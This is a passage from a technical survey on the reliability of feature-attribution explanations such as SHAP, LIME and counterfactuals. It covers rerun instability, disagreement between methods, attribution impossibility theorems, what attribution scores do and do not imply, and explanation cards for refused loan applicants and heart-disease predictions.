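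The bridge example from the section on text shows how misleading the first kind of test can be. Leave-one-out scores the three sentences 0, 0 and 0.05, which ranks the sentence about the ceremony above the two that give the year. It still gets a perfect correlation of 1, because its scores are exactly the changes that the test measures. The Shapley values of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.05 rank the two sentences with the year first, but their correlation with those changes is −1, the worst possible score.

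Cumulative deletion reverses the ranking, with an area of 0.52 for the Shapley order and 0.73 for the leave-one-out order. But this test can have the same problem with other methods. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), a method that zeroes parts of the input is likely to have an advantage in deletion and insertion tests based on changes in probability. The paper therefore measures how often the predicted class flips, which may weaken the advantage.

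### A minimum set of checks

Burger advises against combining such results into one reliability score, because the weights would depend on the application. An analyst can instead report these checks separately:

- **The inputs.** State the population that the explanation covers and the replacement rule, with the shares of altered inputs that are impossible and unusual.
- **The surrogate's error, if there is a surrogate.** Give its error and skill on fresh inputs, near the explained case and over the whole neighbourhood.
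- **Deletion and insertion.** Report both curves beside those for random orders. Use at least two replacement rules, including one that the explanation method did not use.
- **A planted reason.** Run the method with the same settings on a similar model with a known answer, preferably one that contains an interaction.
- **A repeated run.** Draw a new sample of altered inputs and report how often the top feature changes.
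- **Scrambled weights, if the method reads the model's internals.** Keep the signs of the attributions and name the measure of similarity.

If the explanation supports a specific claim, the analyst should also test that claim with a direct query.

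## Testing stability across reruns, methods and retrained models

An explanation can change because the analyst draws a new random sample, switches to another method or explains a retrained model. In Burger's census experiment, a new sample alone changed the top feature for 8% of people. These three causes need separate checks, because only disagreement between reruns proves an error.

### Running the same method again

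Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, trained five types of model on four datasets and explained each test case five times with SHAP. The model, case and prediction stayed the same across the five runs, and only the random seed changed, so each run drew a new set of 100 training cases as reference data. The table shows how often the runs disagreed about the most important feature for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data.

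| Dataset | Cases explained | Two runs disagree | The five runs do not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On Give Me Some Credit, which records whether borrowers fell seriously behind on payments, 49% of the pairs of runs also had different features in the top three, although the scores changed little. Several features probably had small and nearly equal scores, so a slight change reordered them. The dataset has only ten features and SHAP evaluated every subset of them, so the disagreement came from the choice of the 100 reference cases.

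A confident prediction can still have an unstable explanation. The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but no feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. The feature "number of existing credits" ranked from second to eleventh. This applicant was unusual, since the median applicant had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four runs.

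### Setting the query budget

To check for this kind of instability, the analyst can repeat the explanation at least five times and look at two features whose order matters. Let Δ be the average gap between their scores and s the standard deviation of the gap across runs. If the gaps roughly follow a normal distribution, a single run reverses the order with probability Φ(−Δ/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since s² is inversely proportional to the sample size, the analyst can lower this probability to 5% with

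new sample size = old sample size × 2.71·s²/Δ²

The factor 2.71 is the square of 1.645, the point that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time.

Suppose we explain the loan applicant (+1, +1, +1) by drawing reference applicants at random. With a single reference applicant, savings get 0.2 or 0 with equal probability. The term gets 0.6 if the reference applicant is a business that wants a short loan, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise. The gap between the term and savings therefore averages 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.28, so the formula gives 84 reference applicants. Savings would wrongly outrank the term in about 26% of runs with ten reference applicants and about 3% with 100.

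Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, s. If the true spread is twice the estimate, the analyst needs four times the calculated sample. It also matters whether the analyst enlarges the sample of reference cases or the sample of feature sets. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, increasing the reference cases from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of run pairs with different top-three features from 49% to 19%. On German Credit, which has 16 features, Hwang and colleagues used all the training data as reference cases, but the top-three features for neural networks still differed in about 9% to 13% of comparisons. SHAP was sampling 1,024 of the 65,536 possible feature sets.

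Running more queries may take too long. A single run over the 9,000 Give Me Some Credit cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. If the analyst can't run enough queries to tell which of two features ranks higher, they should report the two as tied.

### Using different methods on the same model

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, the order of those features, and whether their scores were positive or negative. All but one thought that the sizes of the scores were not comparable between methods.

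The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. The last column below compares our loan applicant's Shapley values (0.15 for the term, 0.15 for the applicant type and 0.10 for savings) with LIME's coefficients at q = 0.6 (0.075, 0.075 and 0.10). The comparison uses k = 3 and lists the term before the applicant type when they tie.

| Measure | What it calculates | SHAP and LIME |
|---|---|---|
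| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both lists contain | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both contain with the same sign | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both contain in the same position | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both put in the same order | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings | −0.5 |

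The same two explanations agree perfectly on two measures and not at all on two others. Feature agreement is also high by chance when k is close to the number of features. In one test, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, where two random lists would share 71% of their features on average.

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on tables, news articles and photographs. The sampling methods ran until their results settled, or with far more samples than earlier work had recommended, so sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement between methods. On the news articles, rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same image patches and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad,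 two gradient-based methods that scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

In a separate online study, practitioners chose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. These results describe practice in early 2022, before researchers had a general account of why the methods disagree.

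*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight common methods all fit a linear model to the model being explained, but over different neighbourhoods and with different measures of error. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion switch features on and off and match the model's outputs. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input and matches the model's gradients.

These differences can reverse a ranking even when the model is linear. For the model 2a + b at the input a = 1, b = 5, SmoothGrad gives a score of 2 to a and 1 to b, which are the slopes, or how much the output rises when each feature increases by one. Occlusion with zero as the replacement gives 2 to a and 5 to b, which is how much the output falls when each feature is set to zero.

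The paper also proves a "no free lunch" theorem. If the model is too complex for the explanation's form, an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood must be inaccurate in another, so no method can be the best for every neighbourhood. The loan model is too complex for a linear explanation, which will always miss the score of at least one of the eight applicants by 0.3 or more.

If two methods still disagree when they explain the same output with the same replacement rule and enough samples, the cause is probably that they use different neighbourhoods. Agreement is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because two methods can share a fault, such as an unsuitable replacement value, and because developers can train a model to increase agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to control the amount of disagreement during training, which changes the model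 rather than correcting the explanations.

### Retraining a model without changing its accuracy

Suppose the lender trains its loan model twice. The first model uses the savings column S, and the second uses its exact copy, D. The two models give each real applicant the same score, so no accuracy test on real applicants can distinguish them. With marginal replacement, their Shapley values for our applicant are as follows.

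| Model | S | D |
|---|---|---|
| Reads S | 0.10 | 0 |
| Reads D | 0 | 0.10 |

Both rows are faithful, and they rank the columns in opposite orders. Conditional replacement avoids the reversal only because it gives every column the same value, 0.05, in both models.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can avoid this conflict. They checked the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. They define three properties:

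- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution for j is larger.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts one of any two features above the other, so it allows no ties.

The theorem assumes only that two models exist whose attributions put j and k in opposite orders. The proof is short:

1. A complete ranking has to choose an order, say j above k.
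2. If it is stable, it puts j above k for every model, including the one with the larger attribution for k.
3. To be faithful to that model, it would have to put k above j, which is a contradiction. If the ranking had started with k above j, it would have failed for the other model.

The proof follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the theorem's practical importance depends on how often its assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues show that it holds when two correlated features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training procedure favours neither. In that case, swapping the features inside a model gives an equally accurate model with the attributions swapped. "Faithful" here means agreeing with an attribution method's scores, so the theorem doesn't address whether those scores describe the model well.

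### How often rankings reverse

Caraker and colleagues measured how common the problem is by training 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They ranked features by mean absolute SHAP value and examined pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair, more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

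The survey treats 68% as a lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But chance can also push the figure up. A pair with a true disagreement rate of 5% will still cross the threshold about 8% of the time, and a large dataset may contain hundreds of correlated pairs. The survey shows that reversals are common, but not that most rankings within an unstable dataset are unreliable.

Reversals depend on how close two features are in importance, not just on how correlated they are. In loan data from LendingClub, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but every model ranked age higher because it was about three times as important. Features with similar importance can switch places even without correlation. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated credit scores from a known formula with four independent features. Two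 of the five accurate models reversed the two least important features, which had true importances of 25 and 24.

A reversal can change the reason a lender gives an applicant for refusing a loan. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. Of the 6,602 refused applicants, 43% got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

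Retraining a model can change its explanations more or less than resampling does, depending on the data. On breast cancer data with 569 cases, retraining a neural network made 87% of feature pairs unstable, while rerunning SHAP with 50 reference cases on a single network made 11% unstable. Hwang and colleagues also found that retraining usually had the larger effect on their two small datasets, but reruns varied more on the two large ones. The breast cancer rankings were averages over many cases, and averaging cancels some of the sampling error that affects an explanation of a single prediction.

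### Averaging over retrained models

For a ranking that changes little when the model is retrained, Caraker and colleagues recommend training about 25 models with different seeds, averaging each feature's mean absolute SHAP value, and reporting features as tied when the models don't show a clear difference between them. In simulated data with correlated features, two single models ranked 16% to 19% of the pairs within a correlated group in opposite orders. For two averages over 25 models each, the figure was 3% to 4%. Recomputing SHAP on resampled data for a single model didn't help, because the model still relied more on the same feature.

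A pilot with five models can show which pairs need more work. The analyst calculates

Z = |average gap between the two features| / (s/√M)

where s is now the standard deviation of the gap across the M models. If Z is below 1.96, the order is not yet reliable. The number of models needed to reduce the risk of a reversal to 5% is 2.71·s²/Δ², the same formula as for the query budget. Twenty-five models are therefore enough if the average gap is at least about a third of the spread.

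For tumour perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, the gap was only about 0.15 times the spread, so the formula requires about 120 models. Averages over 25 models still disagreed 30% of the time. The disagreement rate fell to zero with 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so every average probably used the same models.

Averaging attributions across retrained models doesn't describe the deployed model. If half of the retrained loan models use S and half use D, the average attributes 0.05 to each column, even though the lender's model uses only one of them. The average would mislead anyone debugging that model, and it is a poor basis for telling applicants which factors the lender considered. For debugging, Caraker and colleagues recommend using the single model's SHAP values, with a warning about their instability. An outside auditor usually can't retrain the model to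 compute an average.

The lender can keep the explanation faithful by deploying the average of the models' predictions. Shapley values are linear, so the average of an applicant's signed values then explains the deployed score exactly, provided the reference data are the same. Alternatively, the analyst can replace S and D together, as described earlier, which gives the pair the same 0.10 in both models.

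### Stable explanations can still be wrong

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested explanations across a Rashomon set, a group of models that predict about equally well. They checked whether the explanations agreed across models and whether each explanation matched its model's behaviour. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those with errors within 15% of the lowest, which left 16 models for California house prices and 27 for wine quality. They then shifted each feature by the same amount and checked whether features with higher attributions moved the prediction more.

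| Measure | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between a model's attributions and its response to the shifts | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Pairs of models with different top features | 10% | 3% | 12% | Under 1% |

On the wine data, LIME gave nearly all the models the same top feature, but its attributions correlated only weakly with how each model responded to shifts in the features. Attributions can therefore agree almost perfectly across models without closely matching each model's behaviour. The low correlation doesn't prove that the attributions are wrong, because shifting a feature measures something different from a Shapley value. In a linear model, for example, a feature at its average value has a Shapley value of zero, even if shifting it changes the prediction a lot.

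A similar problem arises when analysts summarize the reference data to stabilize SHAP. Hwang and colleagues replaced random reference cases with 100 cluster centres, which made repeated runs nearly identical. But for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 89% of these explanations had different top-three features from an explanation that used all the training data, compared with only 6% when the reference cases were random. The cluster centres are a different set of reference data, so the repeated runs gave consistent explanations relative to a different baseline.

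Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a reliability index of 1/(1 + drift), where drift is the average change in an explanation after a small change to the input, the model or the data. They intend the index to complement tests of faithfulness, not replace them. A program that gave every applicant the same explanation would score a perfect 1. A low index after retraining may even reflect a correct change in the explanation. If the lender replaces the model that uses S with the one that uses D, an explanation that still ranks S above D is stable but wrong about the new model.

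## What may be concluded from an explanation

People tend to take a positive attribution score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero to mean that the feature doesn't matter. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues describe researchers who studied cancer trials and concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' survival.

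Both inferences can fail even when the scores are exact. In the loan model, a private applicant with savings who asks for a short loan gets +0.15 for the term, yet a longer term would lower the score by 0.6. The +0.15 compares this applicant's short term with the terms in the reference data, so the applicant can't infer from it which way to change the term.

SHAP scores for a linear model can mislead in the same way. Each score equals the feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its mean, so a feature with a negative coefficient gets a positive score whenever its value is below average. Anyone who knows that the model is linear can divide the score by that difference to recover the coefficient, but no such correction exists for more flexible models.

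### Three models with the same score

Bilodeau and colleagues' proof covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness, Shapley's efficiency condition, means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

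If a model has a single feature, completeness alone determines that feature's score, which is the prediction minus the average output. Suppose the feature x is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and we explain the input x = 0.5. All three models below output 0.5 for this input and 0 on average, so x gets a score of 0.5 in each.

| Output for x below 0 | Output for x of 0 or more | Effect of raising x slightly from 0.5 |
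|---|---|---|
| x | x | Output rises |
| 0.5 + 2x | 0.5 | None |
| 1 + 3x | 1 − x | Output falls |

The models behave differently near the explained input, but their outputs for negative x offset this difference in the average. The score can also change while the behaviour near the input stays the same. If a model outputs 0.5 for positive x and 0.5 + b·x for negative x, the score is b/4. By choosing b, we can give any score to a feature that has no effect near the input.

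Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a limit on hypothesis tests. A user has to choose between two claims, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", by any rule based on the attributions. The rule's specificity is its probability of being right when the first claim is true, and its sensitivity is its probability of being right when the second is true. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. For any complete and linear method,

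specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip also reaches a total of 1, with one-half for each. The first and third models in the table show why no rule can do better. They have the same score, so a rule based on the score answers "rises" with the same probability, t, for both. It is right about the first with probability t and about the third with probability 1 − t. The argument also holds for models with many features because, by linearity, adding functions of other features leaves this score unchanged.

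The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the explained value and that some reference data lie outside the range the user asks about. The possible models must also include bent lines like those in the table, which ordinary neural networks can represent. Limiting how steep the model can be is not enough to avoid the result. The problem arises with a single fixed model, whereas Caraker and colleagues' impossibility result about rankings concerns retrained models.

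But one pair of models is enough to prove this worst-case theorem, and training might rarely produce such a pair. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also analysed the average case, using simple models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, with widely spread reference data centred on zero, the score and the slope had opposite signs for at least 28% of the models.

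### SHAP scores on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of small images. They took 20 test cases from each dataset, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded the outputs. They used the attributions to judge whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

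SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, LIME and two gradient-based methods sometimes did much better, probably because they measure changes near the input, which is what both questions are about, but they failed in many other cases. On images, no method did much better than chance. The results were similar when the researchers changed features by anywhere from 1% to 50% of their range.

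LIME's success may not carry over to the default software. The researchers' version made small random changes to the numbers and fitted slopes to the outputs, while LIME's usual on/off features don't distinguish an increase from a decrease. The image results are also limited because the researchers tested ten single pixels per image, whereas analysts normally read a saliency map by region. The evidence is strongest for tabular data, where SHAP scores did not reliably show which way to change a feature.

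### Asking the model directly

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a model's diagnosis. The auditor can change the watermark's pixels at random, leave the rest of the image alone, and query the model each time. If any query changes the output, the watermark matters. If a real effect exists, Bilodeau and colleagues give the probability that n queries detect it as

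1 − [1 − (2ε/(L·δ))^p]^n

Here p is the number of features the auditor varies, δ is how far each can move, ε is the size of the effect to detect, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. The term (2ε/(L·δ))^p is the share of the tested region in which the effect must be visible.

With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, this share is 0.4 for a single feature, so five queries detect the effect with a probability of 92%. For ten features it is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500, and detecting the effect with a probability of 90% takes about 22,000 queries (Bilodeau and colleagues give roughly 20,000). They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, however the auditor chooses the queries.

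The formula underestimates the number of queries needed when the largest effect lies at the edge of the tested region, because part of the area around it falls outside that region. In a corner, the factor of 2 disappears and the ten-feature example takes about 22 million queries. The auditor also has to know L, which they cannot establish from queries alone.

A narrower question takes far fewer queries to answer. The auditor needs only one to test whether removing the watermark changes the diagnosis. If it does, the auditor has proof that the watermark matters for this image. If it doesn't, altering the watermark in some other way might still change the diagnosis.

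### What an explanation rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether attributions can settle a particular question. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which they revised in November 2026, Günther and colleagues ask whether the recipient learns anything at all about the model's other predictions. Their definition compares two sets of models:

1. Start with every model the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees.
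2. Keep the models that make the observed prediction for the explained input.
3. From these, select the models that would also receive the same explanation.
4. Draw a random sample of other inputs and compare the combinations of predictions that the models from steps 2 and 3 can produce for it.

The explanation is informative if, for some samples, the models from step 3 can produce fewer combinations. This is a weak requirement. The Shapley values 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10 meet it if the recipient knows that each feature in the loan model has only two values. They rule out, for example, a model that never uses the loan term. But they don't distinguish between the two lenders, who respond differently to a request for a short loan.

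SHAP fails even this test on decision trees of unlimited depth. When features vary continuously, the SHAP scores for an input depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with it. A randomly drawn case almost never shares one, so a deep tree can put each sampled case in its own tiny box, give it any output, and offset the effect on the average elsewhere. The scores are therefore compatible with every combination of predictions for the sampled cases. The same is true of models that add up one deep tree per feature, even though SHAP exactly recovers each feature's contribution to the explained prediction there.

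A tree of depth K has at most 2^K final branches, so a tree of depth three can give only eight different outputs. Once the sampled predictions use all eight, the tree has no other outputs to compensate with, so the SHAP scores rule out some combinations. The recipient can draw this conclusion only if they know that the tree is shallow.

Anchors follow the same pattern. A rule with 95% precision allows exceptions in 5% of the region it covers, and a deep tree can fit any finite sample of exceptions into that 5%. If the precision is exactly 100%, the recipient knows the decision throughout the region, so the anchor is informative for trees of any depth, but sampling can't establish that precision. For shallow trees, anchors are informative at any precision.

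Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem. Günther and colleagues prove that deep trees remain just as unrestricted after any finite number of SHAP explanations, or of anchors that don't overlap. An analyst still can't deduce the model's prediction for the next applicant from a thousand SHAP explanations.

These proofs set a demanding standard, because they rule out even a very unlikely model only if it contradicts the explanation. A recipient who knew which trees training is likely to produce might learn more from the explanation. Günther and colleagues leave that case to future work, and their results cover only tabular data. A lender can make its explanations more useful by stating a limit on the model's complexity, for instance on an explanation card.

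### When the decisive feature scores zero

A score of zero can be wrong in an even simpler sense, because the feature may still be relevant to the prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) calls a feature relevant if its value belongs to a set of values that guarantees the prediction and from which none can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Such a set is like an anchor with 100% precision.

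*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features and four equally likely inputs. The table shows the model's outputs.

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever the value of x₂. Yet the SHAP scores are 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. If we reveal x₁ first, the expected output rises from 0.75 to 1. If we reveal it after x₂, the expected output falls from 1.25 to 1, so the two contributions cancel. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a continuous model of limited steepness with the same problem.

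*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that several such mismatches can occur. Marques-Silva and Huang counted how often they occur across all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four two-valued features. The last column below is derived from their counts.

| Mismatch | Functions with at least one affected input | Share of all inputs affected |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 75% |
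| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The percentages in the first column are much higher because a function counts there if at least one of its 16 inputs is affected. Neither column shows how often trained models are affected, since most of these functions look nothing like a model that someone would train.

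Marques-Silva and Huang's main example shows that Shapley values can mislead a reader who wants to know which features guarantee a prediction. It does not support their broader conclusion that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. The example is a decision tree that outputs 1 only if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. When all four features are 0, the output is 0, and changing x₁ alone would not affect it. Yet x₁ gets the largest score, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. This score misleads only a reader looking for features that guarantee the output, because it correctly shows that x₁ = 0 makes an output of 1 more likely on average.

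*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the mismatches to the value function v rather than to Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) and Létoffé and colleagues therefore set v(A) to 1 if keeping the features in A guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

With this repair, the scores differ between the two lenders. For our approved business, the first lender's scores are 1/2 for the term, 1/2 for the applicant type and 0 for savings. The second lender approves anyone with two of the three favourable values, so each feature gets 1/3. But the repaired scores no longer show the direction or size of an effect, and a set of features that preserves the prediction for 99.9% of inputs is given no weight.

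For complex models, checking a guarantee over every input takes too long, so nuSHAP, a tool described by Létoffé and colleagues, checks only a sample of the model's answers. If few sampled cases share the values fixed by a set of features, that set can seem to guarantee the prediction only because the sample contains no exceptions. The researchers compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0 on handwritten digits. The two tools can therefore measure very different things, but the comparison doesn't show which one a user needs.

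A feature may be unsafe to drop even if its SHAP score is zero for every case in the data. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model on two features whose values lie on a ring. The first feature affects the output, but its SHAP score is zero everywhere on the ring because the model's outputs off the ring cancel the effect.

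Discarding a feature because its SHAP scores are small becomes provably sound if the analyst first shuffles every column separately and then averages the absolute scores over the shuffled rows. A small average then means that dropping the feature changes the output little. This holds for KernelSHAP even when it approximates the exact Shapley values badly. Shuffling creates impossible inputs, so the analyst may keep a feature that matters only for those inputs.

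### Using an interpretable model instead

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions with serious consequences should not depend on explanations of this kind. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person affected can't tell which cases those are.

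Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be rearrested. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had a weight in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs well while using different features.

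Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate. A model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS does. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, nearly three-quarters of the forms will contain an error. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. This evidence comes mostly from tables with meaningful features and is weaker for images or text. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin has proposed allowing black boxes in such decisions only if the deployer can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

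The results of Günther and colleagues support part of this argument. Explanations allow firm conclusions when the recipient knows that the model is simple, and the owner of a simple model, such as the one-line loan formula, can often publish the model itself.

But Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies only to those meant to stand in for the whole model. The explanation "With a short term, you would have scored 0.3" is exactly right, although it leaves out almost everything else about the model. Rudin suggests calling many explanations "summaries of predictions", and *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) similarly treats them as statistics of a function. A town's average income, for example, accurately describes the town without telling us what any one resident earns. An outside auditor also can't replace a company's closed model with a simpler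 one.

Exploratory work needs weaker guarantees. Günther and colleagues accept that an uninformative explanation can be a useful hint for someone exploring data or debugging a model. When LIME highlighted the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, the researchers could confirm the fault by counting how often the word appeared in each group, and they would have lost little time if the hint had been wrong.

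A refused loan applicant usually can't check what an explanation suggests, and may spend years saving money because of it. The lender can query the model to answer the applicant's question, such as whether a short loan would be approved, and report the result. The applicant still has to trust the lender, because a developer can build a model so that its explanations look harmless, as Slack and colleagues showed in 2020.

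## Using and reporting explanations

A faithful explanation is of little use if the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it. User studies show that explanations can help people find a model's faults or predict its output, but the benefit depends heavily on what those people already know.

### Finding faults in a model

In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

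Snow is easy to see and clearly shouldn't determine whether a model labels an animal a wolf. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a harder case, in which the user doesn't know what to look for. They planted artificial cues in datasets, trained models that verifiably relied on them, and tested three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, scores for human-defined concepts, and rankings of the training examples behind a prediction. The explanations were ineffective at revealing the unknown cues, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. For example, a heat map can show that the background affects the prediction, but not that the blur is the reason.

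Feature attributions also raised false alarms by suggesting that a model used a spurious cue when it did not. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on the same task, again with a cue unknown to the user, and concludes more optimistically that some may be effective.

A model may rely on a cue even if its explanation shows nothing suspicious, so an analyst who suspects a cue should test directly whether the model uses it, as one would with a planted cue.

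### Predicting the model and judging its decisions

In the Anchors study described earlier, students could decline to predict the model's decision, so the better explanation depended on how harmful a mistake was. Of all cases for the income model, including those left unanswered, students predicted 61% correctly and 28% wrongly with one LIME explanation, compared with 43% and none with one anchor. LIME was therefore the better aid only if the harm from a wrong prediction is less than about 0.6 times the benefit of a correct one.

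The students and the 30 data scientists who tested MAME had to predict the model's output. Neither group had to notice that a prediction was wrong and overrule it, so these studies don't show whether explanations improve decisions. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction reveals the error only to someone who knows enough about the subject. A doctor who reads that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk can object, knowing that asthma is dangerous. A loan officer may not know what effect the age of a customer's account should have.

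### A card for a refused loan

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides an explanation should also state what the reader may conclude from it. Their explanation cards add measurements of where the explanation holds and plain-language instructions for reading it to the output of an ordinary method.

The 32-year-old whose bank advised her to save $10,000 would probably make three assumptions. She would expect that saving even more does no harm, that the advice still holds when she is two years older, and that the bank gives similar people similar advice. None of these has to be true of a complex model. The card for the German credit applicant, whose advice was to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks, addresses each one:

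| Assumption | What the card tells the applicant |
|---|---|
| Going further does no harm | Savings above 100 Deutschmarks are fine |
| Other changes don't matter | Housing and other credits make no difference. Opening a checking account invalidates the advice, and a new job or more dependants may do so |
| Similar people get similar advice | Applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings get the same refusal and the same advice |

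The second row gives the region of stability described earlier, which can be unlimited in some features. The third row describes a similar region around the original application, in which the model refuses everyone and the suggested change works for everyone. Günther and colleagues prove that either region makes the counterfactual informative, while knowing only that the applicant can safely go further in one direction does not make it informative. A region can still be too small to be useful, so the card has to include the region's limits.

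For the business with savings that our lender refused a short loan, a card could read as follows:

> We refused your application because a business needs to ask for a long loan. If you apply again for a long loan, we will approve it whether or not you still have savings, but only if you apply as a business. Other businesses that ask for short loans get the same refusal and the same advice.

Every sentence is easy to check against the eight scores. For a real model, the provider has to compute the limits but can then insert them into a text template automatically.

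However, the German card covers only the current model. If the bank retrains the model before the applicant returns, the region may move. A bank that wants applicants to act on its advice could add an expiry date and promise to honour the advice until then.

Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards reduce misreadings. They cite a 2024 user study by VanNostrand and colleagues as evidence that counterfactuals are easier to understand when they describe a region instead of a point.

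### A card for SHAP scores

The second card is for a doctor who wants to know why a model predicted a certain heart disease risk for a 43-year-old patient. The SHAP score for age is −0.22. The doctor might assume that similar patients have similar scores, and the card tests this by plotting the age scores of the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. The scores are stable in this region if, for each feature, the neighbours' scores are within a stated distance of the patient's.

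If the scores in such a plot rise with age, the doctor may also conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for the same patient at 53. This can be wrong even when the scores are stable. In one of the examples, the scores for age rise with age, but the prediction for the explained patient falls. The plot shows only the score for age, but changing a patient's age can also change the scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

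The card therefore shows what happens to the prediction itself:

1. Take every patient in the region and vary only the age, querying the model each time.
2. Record how much each patient's prediction changes.
3. Draw one line through the largest change at each age and another through the smallest.

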